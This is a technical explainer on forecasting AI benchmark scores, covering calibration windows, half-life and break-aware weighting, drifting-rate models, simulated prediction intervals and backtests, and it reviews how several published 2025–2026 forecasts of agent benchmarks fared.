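Zhu's main estimate is that the price per token fell by 0.51 a year in logs from January 2025 to July 2026. Starting the window one month later reduces the estimate to 0.43. Two months, in which new models entered the market, account for half of the total change. Frontier scores also rise in steps when developers release new models, so a forecaster should check how much the forecast changes when the window starts a month or two earlier or later.

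### Half-life weights

Half-life weighting avoids a sharp cutoff. With a half-life of H years, a score of age a years gets the weight

w = 0.5^(a/H)

The forecaster fits the line by weighted least squares. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each score, is the number of equally weighted scores that would estimate an average with the same precision. With eighteen scores over three years and a half-life of one year, it is about 13.5.

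This weighting discounts old data less than it appears to, because old scores have a large influence on a slope. A score of age a has a weight proportional to 0.5^(a/H), where H is the half-life, but over a long history the slope gives the rate of progress at that age a weight proportional to a · 0.5^(a/H). This weight is zero for the present and peaks at 1.44 half-lives. With a half-life of one year, the rate from almost a year and a half ago therefore has the most influence.

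The next table applies half-life weights to the same break, which occurred one year ago, with six releases a year. It assumes that the data go back far enough for the oldest weights to be negligible.

| Half-life | Effective sample size | Weight of the past year's rate | Slope error, noise 0.1 | Slope error, noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.3 | 76% | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 4 months | 5.8 | 62% | 0.14 | 0.18 |
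| 6 months | 8.7 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 12 months | 17.3 | 15% | 0.29 | 0.29 |

With a half-life of one year, the past year's rate gets only 15% of the weight. To respond to a break within a year, the forecaster needs a half-life of three or four months, which leaves an effective sample of four to six scores. Half-life weights of this kind do about as well as a good flat window, and no single model changes the forecast abruptly by dropping out of the data.

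### Averaging over windows

A forecaster who doesn't know which window is best can average the forecasts from several. In the example with a noise of 0.2, averaging the one-, two- and three-year slopes gives an error of 0.18, slightly lower than any of the three alone. With a noise of 0.1, the error is 0.15, close to the best single window's 0.14. The short window reduces the average's bias, while the longer ones reduce its variance.

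Electricity price forecasters have extensively tested averaging forecasts across calibration windows. Katarzyna Hubicka, Grzegorz Marcjasz and Rafał Weron reported in 2019 that averaging next-day price forecasts from models calibrated on windows of 28 to 728 days was more accurate than using a single "optimal" window. Averaging forecasts from only a few short and a few long windows was even more accurate. Marcjasz, Weron and Tomasz Serafin had found in 2018 that errors varied so much between windows and markets that choosing one window in advance was risky.

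The evidence for averaging forecasts across calibration windows is strong for electricity, where forecasters get new prices every day and can check thousands of forecasts. Benchmark forecasters have far less data to show that averaging works for them. But averaging works because forecasts from windows of different lengths have partly different errors, and that reason is not specific to electricity.

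Time horizons are best averaged as logarithms, because their trend is a straight line on that scale. The three METR forecasts of 19, 37 and 93 hours average to about 40 hours this way. A plain average gives 50 hours because the highest forecast pulls it up. The spread between the forecasts is also useful, so the forecaster should keep it alongside the average.

### Weights for a known or unknown break

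A forecaster who has a good idea of when the break happened can use weights designed for it. Pesaran, Andreas Pick and Mikhail Pranovich derived such weights in 2013. Their simplest case is a series that varies around a constant average, which jumps once. Let n₁ be the number of observations before the break and δ the size of the jump in standard deviations of the noise. The best weight for each old observation, relative to each new one, is

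1 / (1 + n₁ · δ²)

With twelve old observations and a jump of half a standard deviation, each old observation counts a quarter as much as a new one. If there are four new observations, the old ones together get 43% of the weight. With a jump of one standard deviation, their share falls to 19%. The formula resembles partial pooling in that old data keep some weight as long as their bias is small compared with the noise in the new data.

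If the date of the jump is unknown, the forecaster can average the weights over all possible dates. Suppose the jump is large and equally likely at any point in the data. For each possible date, the observations after it get equal weight and the earlier ones get none. Averaging over the dates gives an observation a fraction x of the way through the data a weight proportional to −ln(1 − x). This is 0.11 a tenth of the way through, 0.69 in the middle, and 2.30 nine tenths of the way through.

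These formulas are for averages, but the same idea works for a trend line with a change of rate. The forecaster fits the line with a break to all the data, then multiplies the estimated change of rate by a factor between 0 and 1. The best factor is

c² / (c² + s²)

where c is the likely size of the change and s is the standard error of its estimate. In the example, c is 0.337, the difference between the two rates. With three years of data and a break at a known date, the factor is 0.87 for a noise of 0.1 and 0.63 for a noise of 0.2. The slope errors are 0.09 and 0.16, lower than for any single line.

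This works so well because the old data show the level at which the faster period started. That advantage disappears if ability also jumped at the break, as it may have when reasoning models arrived. The forecaster then has to estimate the jump too, or use only scores from after it.

### A rate that drifts

Progress can also change speed gradually or repeatedly. A model with a drifting rate allows for this without a break date or a window:

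ability next month = ability this month + rate this month

rate next month = rate this month + random change

measured score = ability + noise

The Kalman filter, a standard method, updates the estimates of ability and rate after every new score. If the score is above the forecast, the filter raises both. How much it raises the rate depends on how large the random changes are relative to the noise.

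Suppose the rate typically changes by 0.2 units over a year. One year after the break in the example, the estimated rate has moved about 79% of the way to the new rate if the noise is 0.1, and about 56% if the noise is 0.2. So the filter gives recent scores less influence when they are noisier, an adjustment that a forecaster with a fixed window would have to make by hand.

The table compares the methods. The last column uses the higher noise level but assumes that the rate never changed.

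| Method | Slope error, break, noise 0.1 | Slope error, break, noise 0.2 | Slope error, no break, noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-year window | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2-year window | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3-year window | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Average of the three windows | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Half-life of 4 months | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Drifting rate | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 3 years with a reduced break | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

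The drifting rate does well in all three cases, but the comparison favours it somewhat because its setting, a yearly change of 0.2, is about what one break of 0.337 in three years implies. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the size of the changes from a history with perhaps one clear break. If that estimate is close to zero, the model becomes a single line through all the data. A prior that rules out very small changes prevents this.

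In a 2017 paper, Atsushi Inoue, Lu Jin and Barbara Rossi proposed a way to choose a window when coefficients change gradually. They first estimate the current coefficients with a regression that allows coefficients to change over time. They then treat these estimates as the true values and choose the window whose forecast has the smallest estimated error. This tended to improve forecasts of US inflation and especially output growth. Benchmark forecasters could use the same method, but with a dozen or so records, the estimates from the first step would often be too noisy to distinguish between windows.

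### Longer windows for slopes and loadings

A forecaster can use different windows for different parts of the forecasting model. A benchmark's questions don't change when progress speeds up, so its slope and difficulty stay the same. If ability starts rising twice as fast, scores rise faster too, but an AI model of a given ability still gets the same expected score. Old AI models therefore remain useful for estimating slopes and difficulties even when they are misleading about the current rate of progress.

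Using older scores makes the slope estimate much more precise. Suppose frontier ability rises by 14 ECI points a year, six models a year have scores on a benchmark, and the noise is 0.4 logits. One year of data gives the slope a standard error of 0.040, and two years give 0.014. If slopes vary between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 0.05, as in the pooling example, the second year raises the weight on the benchmark's own slope from 61% to 92%. Applying half-life weights to every score would lose much of this gain. It's better to let only the rate of the shared trend respond to recent data.

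*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) provides some evidence that question difficulties are stable. It uses data from a data-analysis agent that its developers tested repeatedly on 519 questions. She and Lin estimated each question's difficulty from earlier runs, chose 200 questions across the range of difficulty, and used them to predict the full scores of 287 later runs. To find out how much history they needed, they repeated this with ten calibration windows of different lengths, all ending on the same day.

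The average error was 1.40 percentage points with the full four weeks (287 runs) and 1.41 with a single day (14 runs). Across all ten windows, it ranged from 1.35 to 1.59 points, and longer windows were not consistently better. Difficulties estimated from this agent also worked for five other families of agents, with an error of 1.47 points.

Old runs therefore did no harm but added little. She and Lin suggest this may be because the agent was fairly mature and changed little from day to day. The study covered 52 days, so it doesn't show that difficulties stay constant over several years. It also predicted the scores of existing agents from part of a test, which is much easier than predicting the ability of future ones.

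Slopes can still appear to change if developers train on a benchmark's questions or an evaluator changes the test setup. In Zhu's study, the extra price that buyers paid for a given increase in ability halved between the first and last windows, but it rose when he left out six benchmarks with signs of contamination. The study relates ability to price rather than to scores, but it shows why a forecaster should compare early and late estimates before pooling them.

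The window for loadings should fall between the two. A new training method can permanently change how strongly a domain responds to the shared trend, but one year of data for one domain is rarely enough to measure the change. A forecaster can estimate the loadings from all comparable data and model recent shifts with the heavily pooled changes described in the previous section.

### The case for each kind of window

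The best argument for favoring recent data is that developers now train and run models differently than they did in 2020, so old models are weak evidence of how quickly current methods improve. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* questions the value of the earliest points for forecasting and says that obtaining the latest ones is more important. Its straight-line model, fitted only to METR's newer data, gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

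The best argument for a long calibration window is that fast periods can end. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. But its author expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power, because developers could then no longer increase that share of spending much faster than the total.

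If that is right, the old rate becomes more relevant for more distant forecasts. Suppose progress now runs at 0.689 units a year, and at the end of each year there is a 30% chance that it permanently returns to the old rate of 0.352. The expected rate is 0.689 in the first year, 0.588 in the second and 0.517 in the third. A one-year forecast should use the new rate alone, but a three-year forecast should use the average of these three rates, 0.598, which gives the old rate about a quarter of the weight.

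Forecasters also need long histories for other parts of the forecast. METR used data from 2019 to March 2025 to show that an exponential curve fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one, and a single year of data would hardly have been enough for that. Forecasters also need a history with several breaks to estimate how often breaks happen and how large they are. So even a forecaster who estimates today's rate from the past year should use older data to judge how much that rate might change.

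Forecasts of up to a year should give recent data most of the weight. The 2024 break appears in several measures and roughly coincides with a technical change, and a single line fits the ECI records since then well. Forecasts of several years should give more weight to the long-run average, because there is no comparable reason to expect the current rate to last that long.

### Choosing before seeing the forecast

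Because windows give such different results, a forecaster can find one to support almost any expectation. The safest protection is to write down the candidate windows and their weights before calculating any forecast. For a frontier trend, a reasonable default is to weight windows of one, two and three years equally, leaving out any window with fewer than six records. Data that aren't comparable, for example because the test setup changed, should be left out of every window.

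The forecaster should depart from equal weights only for a reason that doesn't depend on the resulting forecast, such as the arrival of a new kind of model at a known date. The forecaster shouldn't choose a window just because it would have predicted the latest record, since that record may have been due to luck.

Past accuracy can help forecasters choose the weights, provided that each past forecast uses only weights they could have chosen at the time. This evidence arrives late for one-year forecasts, since one made in October 2025 can't be scored until October 2026. Three years of monthly forecasts cover only about three separate years of progress, because the outcome periods of the 36 forecasts overlap heavily. A difference in accuracy between two windows over three years could easily be chance, so the weights should stay close to equal unless the difference is very large.

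Sometimes a forecaster finds a fault in the data only after seeing the result. Zhu had set a rule that put August 2026 in his window for the price per token, and including that month would have raised the yearly fall from 0.51 to 0.73. He then noticed that August's prices came from a different kind of source, and that 286 of July's 295 price series ended before August. For models with prices in both months, the median change was zero. He ended the window in July, explained that he had overruled his own rule, and reported both results. A forecaster who changes a window late should do the same, so readers can see how much the change affects the forecast.

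## Prediction intervals and backtests

The fitted trend gives only one score for each future date, whatever window the forecaster chooses. A useful forecast also needs a range of plausible scores. The forecaster can estimate that range by simulation, then use backtests to check whether such ranges would have been accurate in the past.

### Simulating a forecast

In a simulation, the forecaster generates thousands of possible futures and counts how often each outcome occurs. Each future takes six steps:

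1. Draw one plausible set of parameters from the fitted model, including the slopes, difficulties and loadings and the trend's current level and rate. They should all come from the same draw because their errors are related. For example, a draw with a high difficulty for one benchmark usually has high abilities for the models with scores on it.
2. Draw a path for the shared trend, with random changes in its rate and perhaps a small chance of a break. Within one future, every benchmark uses the same path.
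3. Draw a path for each domain's deviation, and add it to the shared trend times the domain's loading.
4. Convert ability to an expected score with each benchmark's slope and difficulty, then undo the correction for the floor and ceiling.
5. Add score noise, since models with the same ability get different scores. To forecast a record, draw scores for several models and keep the highest.
6. Save the scores for each forecast date, and the first date on which each benchmark passes any threshold of interest.

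With 10,000 simulated futures, the forecaster sorts the scores for a given date from lowest to highest. The 5,000th score is the median, and the 1,000th and 9,000th are the ends of the 80% interval.

Epoch AI plots the actual scores around each benchmark's curve, and their scatter gives a rough idea of how much noise to add.

### From ability to an interval

Suppose a forecaster expects frontier ability in a domain to be 165 ECI points a year from now. The standard deviation of the error is 4 points for the shared trend and 3 points for the domain's deviation from it. If the two errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points. If they are also normally distributed, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations in each direction, from 158.6 to 171.4.

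The table converts these abilities to scores on two benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 160. The last column adds score noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points at an expected score of 50%.

| Slope | Median forecast | 80% interval | 80% interval with score noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 74% | 43–92% | 42–92% |
| 0.08 | 60% | 47–71% | 46–73% |

The same uncertainty about ability gives a range of 49 points on the steep benchmark and 24 on the shallow one. The steep benchmark's interval is lopsided because its curve flattens near the ceiling. Low scores are further from the median than high ones, so the average simulated score is about 71%, three points below the median. Reporting the average minimises the expected squared error, while reporting the median minimises the expected absolute error.

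Both intervals treat the benchmark's slope and difficulty as known. If the benchmark is new and its difficulty has a standard error of 10 points, the combined standard deviation rises to 11.2 and the steep benchmark's interval widens to 12–98%. Learning more about a new benchmark's difficulty can therefore narrow the forecast more than a better trend estimate would.

### Errors that affect every domain

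If a second domain has the same two standard deviations and the same loading, both forecasts contain the same shared-trend error, while their deviations are independent. The correlation between their total errors is the shared variance divided by the total variance, 16/25 = 0.64.

The chance that both scores come out above their 80% intervals is about 4%, compared with 1% if the errors were independent. A forecaster who simulates the benchmarks separately will therefore underestimate how often both scores are higher than expected, or both lower.

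Forecasting more domains does little to average out these errors. Across five such domains, the error in average ability has a standard deviation of √(16 + 9/5) = 4.2 points, compared with 2.2 if the errors were independent. The correlation also tends to grow with the length of the forecast. If the shared error comes entirely from an uncertain rate, it doubles from 4 to 8 points in the second year, while the error from a wandering deviation grows only from 3 to 4.2. This raises the correlation to 0.78.

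A shared data source can have the same effect. Costa's audit included results from 16 sources, but most came from METR, so the results were as concentrated as if they had come from 1.85 equally represented sources.

### Crossing dates

Forecasters often want to know when a benchmark will pass a threshold. On the steep benchmark, a score of 90% requires an ability of 160 + 2.2/0.21 = 170.5. Suppose the frontier is at 151 today and the expected rate is 14 points a year, with a standard deviation of 4.

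| Rate | Time until the expected score reaches 90% |
|---|---|
| 18 points a year | 13 months |
| 14 points a year | 17 months |
| 10 points a year | 23 months |

The slow rate delays the crossing by almost seven months, but the fast rate brings it forward by less than four. Intervals for crossing dates therefore usually extend further on the late side, even when uncertainty about the rate is symmetrical.

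In some simulation runs, the benchmark won't pass the threshold before the run ends. The forecaster should count these runs as crossing after the last simulated date, because leaving them out would make the median date too early.

### Designing a backtest

To backtest a model, the forecaster picks several past start dates, perhaps one per quarter, and fits the model to the data available at each. Epoch AI compared its eight trend curves this way. With a single start date, the result depends too much on whether a break in the trend happened to follow.

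Scores from after the start date can leak into a backtest through the ability estimates, because the ECI's joint fit revises the estimates for old models as new results arrive. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a revision of two ECI points can change a forecast from 50% to 60%. The forecaster therefore has to re-estimate the abilities, slopes, difficulties and loadings at every start date. The backtest should also apply corrections for faulty questions only from the date the faults were published.

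In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu kept training and test data separate when predicting hidden benchmark scores. He standardised the scores using averages and spreads calculated only from the models in the training set, and he chose the settings of his prediction methods in a separate inner test. A backtest needs the same separation, but with the data divided by date.

A backtest can use later data to measure outcomes. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) divides model releases into half-year periods and uses the three most capable earlier models to determine which questions count as saturated. It then measures the new models' ability on the remaining questions, with each question's difficulty fixed across periods. The methods it tests can use the new models' responses, so they don't forecast the ability of unreleased models. But the paper's way of measuring outcomes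 would also suit a backtest of ability forecasts.

The choice of benchmarks can leak information too. If a forecaster tests only on benchmarks that still receive new scores today, the sample leaves out many on which progress was fast, because evaluators tend to drop saturated benchmarks. A model that predicts slow progress then looks better than it should. It's safer to include every benchmark that met a fixed rule at the start date, such as having at least five scores.

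The forecaster should also decide in advance which results will count as outcomes. Willison (2026) notes in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that SWE-bench's official leaderboard is not updated often, so a good forecast could look much too high if the forecaster scored it against an old entry.

Every backtest needs simple baselines. One assumes that the latest record won't change, and another fits a separate curve to each benchmark. If a shared-trend model can't beat these baselines, its extra parameters aren't improving its forecasts.

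Forecasters can check central forecasts by their average error and intervals by their coverage. But coverage alone rewards very wide intervals, since a range of 0–100% always contains the outcome. The interval score also penalizes width. For an 80% interval, it is the width plus ten times how far the outcome falls outside the interval, and lower scores are better.

| Outcome | Score for the interval 43–92% | Score for the interval 60–80% |
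|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49 | 20 |
| 95% | 49 + 10 × 3 = 79 | 20 + 10 × 15 = 170 |

Small samples make all these comparisons uncertain. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, reports that its system led the best single alternative by 0.010 on 1,810 paired questions, with a margin of error of about 0.003. With 36 questions of the same kind, the margin would be about 0.021, twice the lead. Comparisons of benchmark forecasts with a common start date are even more uncertain, because the forecasts' errors are correlated.

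### Six methods on 38 models

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports the published backtest closest to this design. Two of its six methods predict a benchmark's frontier score directly, with an S-curve over either release date or training compute. The other four first fit a straight line from date or compute to a general measure of frontier ability, then use an S-curve to convert that measure into a score.

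The study used two measures of general ability. One is PC-1, the first principal component of models' scores on several benchmarks. The other is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick which of two models' answers they prefer.

The data covered 38 models and six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Pimpale and colleagues divided the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on.

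They first tested only the conversion from each measure to benchmark scores, using the later models' actual values for the measure. The root mean square error was 6.8 percentage points for PC-1, 8.0 for Elo, 10.2 for compute and 14.6 for release date. To keep this test fair, they excluded the target benchmark from PC-1 and calculated PC-1 only from data available at the time.

The next table gives the typical errors of the complete methods in percentage points, for frontier models only.

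| General measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct forecast) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

For forecasts that started from the release date, using Elo reduced the error by about a quarter and using PC-1 reduced it by about a third. Forecasts that went from compute to Elo had the largest error of all, so using a general measure doesn't always help. These differences are uncertain because each group had few frontier models.

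Some test periods were only two months long, and Pimpale and colleagues point out that they have little evidence about longer forecasts. The table reports error but not coverage. Anyone repeating the test with Elo should use the ratings published at each start date, because a model's rating depends on which other models are in the pool.

### The forecasts for early 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast three benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. They used release dates and Elo ratings because most frontier models have a rating but many lack the scores needed for PC-1.

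The forecasts for simple agents and for the best publicly known agents are separate because the software around the model made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple agent and 62.2% with the best public one.

In a review of a forecasting survey, Epoch AI gives the best results as of the end of 2025. Cybench consists of cybersecurity competition tasks. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research tasks, where a score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches human experts.

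| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Best result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best agents | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, best agents | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench, little tuning of agents | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The first forecast was too high by about 0.5 logits and the second too low by about 0.9. At the rates each forecast implied, these errors equal roughly three and six months of progress. The RE-Bench comparison is less fair, because the forecast used agents that METR hadn't tuned much, and the result covers only five of the seven tasks.

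For crossing dates, Pimpale and colleagues refitted their method to 10,000 resampled datasets.

| Threshold | Forecast date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, best agents | March 2026 | October 2025 – September 2027 |
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, simple agent | January 2028 | – |
| 90% on Cybench, best agents | December 2026 | April 2026 – April 2029 |
| Expert level (1.0) on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 – May 2033 |

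The SWE-bench forecast for the best agents was close. Steel, a site that collects results from different sources, lists 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, and 93.9% for Claude Mythos, so the record probably passed 90% in spring 2026. On RE-Bench, a model had passed the expert level by the end of 2025, about a year before the forecast's central date. Cybench scores also passed the forecast threshold early, since VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* reports a 93% success rate in 2026.

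The forecast for simple agents was much too slow. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% with Mini-SWE-agent by 1 September 2026, sixteen months before the forecast date for 90%. The forecast implies roughly 70% for that month. SWE-bench describes Mini-SWE-agent as a simple loop with no tools beyond a command line. The agent that Pimpale and colleagues built was similarly basic, though it also had a Python shell and a file editor. Claude Opus 5 used about 1.1 million tokens per task, less than the 2 million they allowed.

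The most likely explanation is that reasoning models progressed faster, as they had warned might happen. Almost all their data came from models without long reasoning. Newer models can do much of the planning and checking that earlier ones needed special software for. Resampling can't account for such a change, because each resampled dataset contains only models from the old period. It measures how much the result depends on which models are in the data, on the assumption that the same trend continues.

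### Overall ability until 2028

The September 2024 forecast that Ho and colleagues tested fell short for the same reason. Every model that advanced the frontier in the following year was a reasoning model. The shortfall was small on their ability scale, but small errors in ability can matter on steep benchmarks. If ability turns out 0.1 units (about 2.4 ECI points) higher than forecast, a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and a forecast of 50% will reach 62%.

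Ho and colleagues' backtest has only one start date, September 2024, and it compares abilities instead of benchmark scores. They describe extending the trend line from that date but don't mention refitting the abilities with only the scores available then, so later data may have influenced the starting point.

The forecast assumes that the frontier keeps gaining 0.55 units a year, which would take it to about 4.4 units, or roughly 192 ECI points, by October 2028. So far, progress has been slightly faster. Claude Fable 5's ECI of 162.5 in June 2026 corresponds to about 3.2 units, while extrapolating from GPT-5 at the forecast rate gives 3.1 for that date.

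Ho and colleagues also convert ability into METR's time horizon, using a relationship fitted to models with both measurements:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

They forecast a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula gives 17 weeks at an ability of 4.5 if a week has 168 hours, or about 71 weeks if it has 40 working hours. Each 0.1-unit change in ability changes the horizon by about 45%, so at 4.4 the formula gives 11 weeks of 168 hours.

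The forecast interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks is probably too narrow. The 95% interval for the yearly rate is 0.45 to 0.67 units, so its ends differ by 0.66 units after three years. That difference corresponds to a factor of e^(3.69 × 0.66) = 11.4 in the horizon, almost exactly the ratio of 30 weeks to 2.6. The forecast interval therefore seems to include only the uncertainty in the slope, and not errors in the conversion or the possibility of a break in the trend. The interval for the rate also excludes the 0.689 estimated for the period since April 2024.

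### When models might pass human experts

The four-axis version of the ECI includes groups of people, so its modellers could forecast when AI models will overtake each group. For each plausible set of abilities, they traced the record on each axis over time and extended it at the rate measured over an 18-month window.

That window begins in early 2025, after the first reasoning models came out. The forecasts therefore assume that the pace since then will continue, an assumption examined in the previous section. They omit the legacy axis, which has no usable trend.

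The table separates the six runs that agreed on where to place the human groups from the other four.

| Axis | Forecast from six runs | Forecast from the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Models reach domain experts by spring 2027 and pass top performers by mid-2028 | Models are still below average people |
| Agentic capabilities | Models reach skilled generalists around August 2026 and pass committees of experts by mid-2027 | Models will soon have passed every human group |
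| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Models have already passed every human group, with probabilities of 85% to 95% | Human groups hardly move |

The two solutions fit the scores equally well, and switching between them moves the dates by a few months to several years. The six-to-four split doesn't mean the first solution has a 60% probability, so reporting both sets of dates is more honest than averaging them. Better measurements of human performance would help most on the agentic axis, where the human groups have only a few scores.

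The 95% intervals from the six runs all end by 2035, but they are several years wider than the 80% intervals. In the other four runs, only the fluid-intelligence intervals stay fairly narrow.

The modellers also checked whether their prediction intervals for benchmark scores had the right width. For each score in the table, they calculated the share of the model's predicted distribution that lay below it. If the intervals were correct, these shares would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Instead they clustered in the middle, which means the intervals were too wide.

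The check used scores already in the table, but crossing dates also depend on how fast models improve in the future, so this result doesn't show that the intervals for those dates are too wide. The accuracy of the dates is still unknown, and the modellers plan to run a backtest on an older snapshot of their data.

### People's forecasts for 2025

Human forecasts are another useful baseline, since people can consider information that isn't in the scores. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked participants to forecast the best scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 forecasters, most of whom worked in AI or had studied it.

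| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the median forecasts were off by an average of 10 percentage points. A forecast of no change would have been off by 30 points, even starting from the higher scores that OpenAI announced for o3 while the survey was open.

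Across all five benchmarks, 81% of the individual intervals contained the result, almost exactly the stated 80%. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than the number of intervals suggests, because the 684 intervals concern only five outcomes and a single surprising result can make many people's intervals miss at once. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review, so the coverage figure for that benchmark may be based on the old result.

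The survey also shows how much the starting data matter. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains that the organisers didn't know about a US government evaluation on Cybench during the survey. The listed score of 35% may therefore have been out of date, which could explain part of the 20-point miss. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts*, predictions generally rose after the o3 announcement. On FrontierMath, they went from about 30% below the eventual result to about 10% above it.

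Part of that overshoot may come from comparing different tests. OpenAI's own test gave o3 a score of about 25%, while Epoch AI, whose results decided the outcome, found at most 18.7%. The review's author had also expected FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50% by the end of 2025, partly because of simulations based on the few scores available, and he thinks he overreacted to o3.

He doubted that faulty questions had held the SWE-bench Verified record near 81%, and the later score of 97% supports his doubt. On RE-Bench, some people predicted scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven tasks. Setting a ceiling in the model prevents this mistake, though the ceiling's value is debatable. Pimpale and colleagues set theirs at 1.67.

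The human and Elo forecasts were similar on two benchmarks. The median person predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified and 62% on Cybench, and the Elo method predicted 87% and 66%. Both were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench, so averaging them would hardly have helped. People did much better than the Elo method on RE-Bench, although they were asked about the best result, which the Elo method did not forecast.

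Individual forecasters, like models, can be consistently too optimistic or pessimistic. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its staff did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast. But one of them did worst on SWE-bench Verified and two did worst on RE-Bench, in each case because they expected too much progress. Another participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

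### Measuring the gain from sharing and pooling

No published backtest appears to isolate how much either a shared trend or partial pooling improves benchmark forecasts. The reduction from 12.5 to 8.2 points with PC-1 is the closest evidence that a shared trend helps. But some of that gain could come from extra data, because the PC-1 method fits its conversion curve to all models, while the direct method fits its curve only to frontier models. None of the six methods pools slopes or difficulties across benchmarks.

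To separate the effects, a forecaster can compare methods that differ in only one respect, using the same scores and start dates for all of them. *One Capability or Many?* has a similar ladder of five predictors, beginning with release date and scale alone. For benchmark forecasts, the ladder could look like this:

| Method | Change from the row above |
|---|---|
| Latest record stays the same | – |
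| Separate trend for each benchmark | Extrapolates past progress |
| Separate trends with partially pooled rates | Adds pooling |
| Shared trend with equal loadings | Replaces the separate trends with a common one |
| Shared trend with estimated loadings and deviations | Lets domains differ |

The difference between the second and third rows measures the gain from pooling. This gain should be largest for benchmarks with few scores, so the forecaster should report new and old benchmarks separately. If the gain were just as large for benchmarks with forty scores, it would probably have another cause.

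Testing convincingly whether a shared trend improves forecasts will take time. Suppose it reduces the average error by 3 points, but the reduction varies from one test period to another with a standard deviation of 6 points. With four independent periods, the standard error is 6/√4 = 3 points, as large as the gain. Sixteen periods would reduce it to 1.5 points, but if each period lasts six months, that requires eight years of data, which is longer than most benchmarks remain useful.
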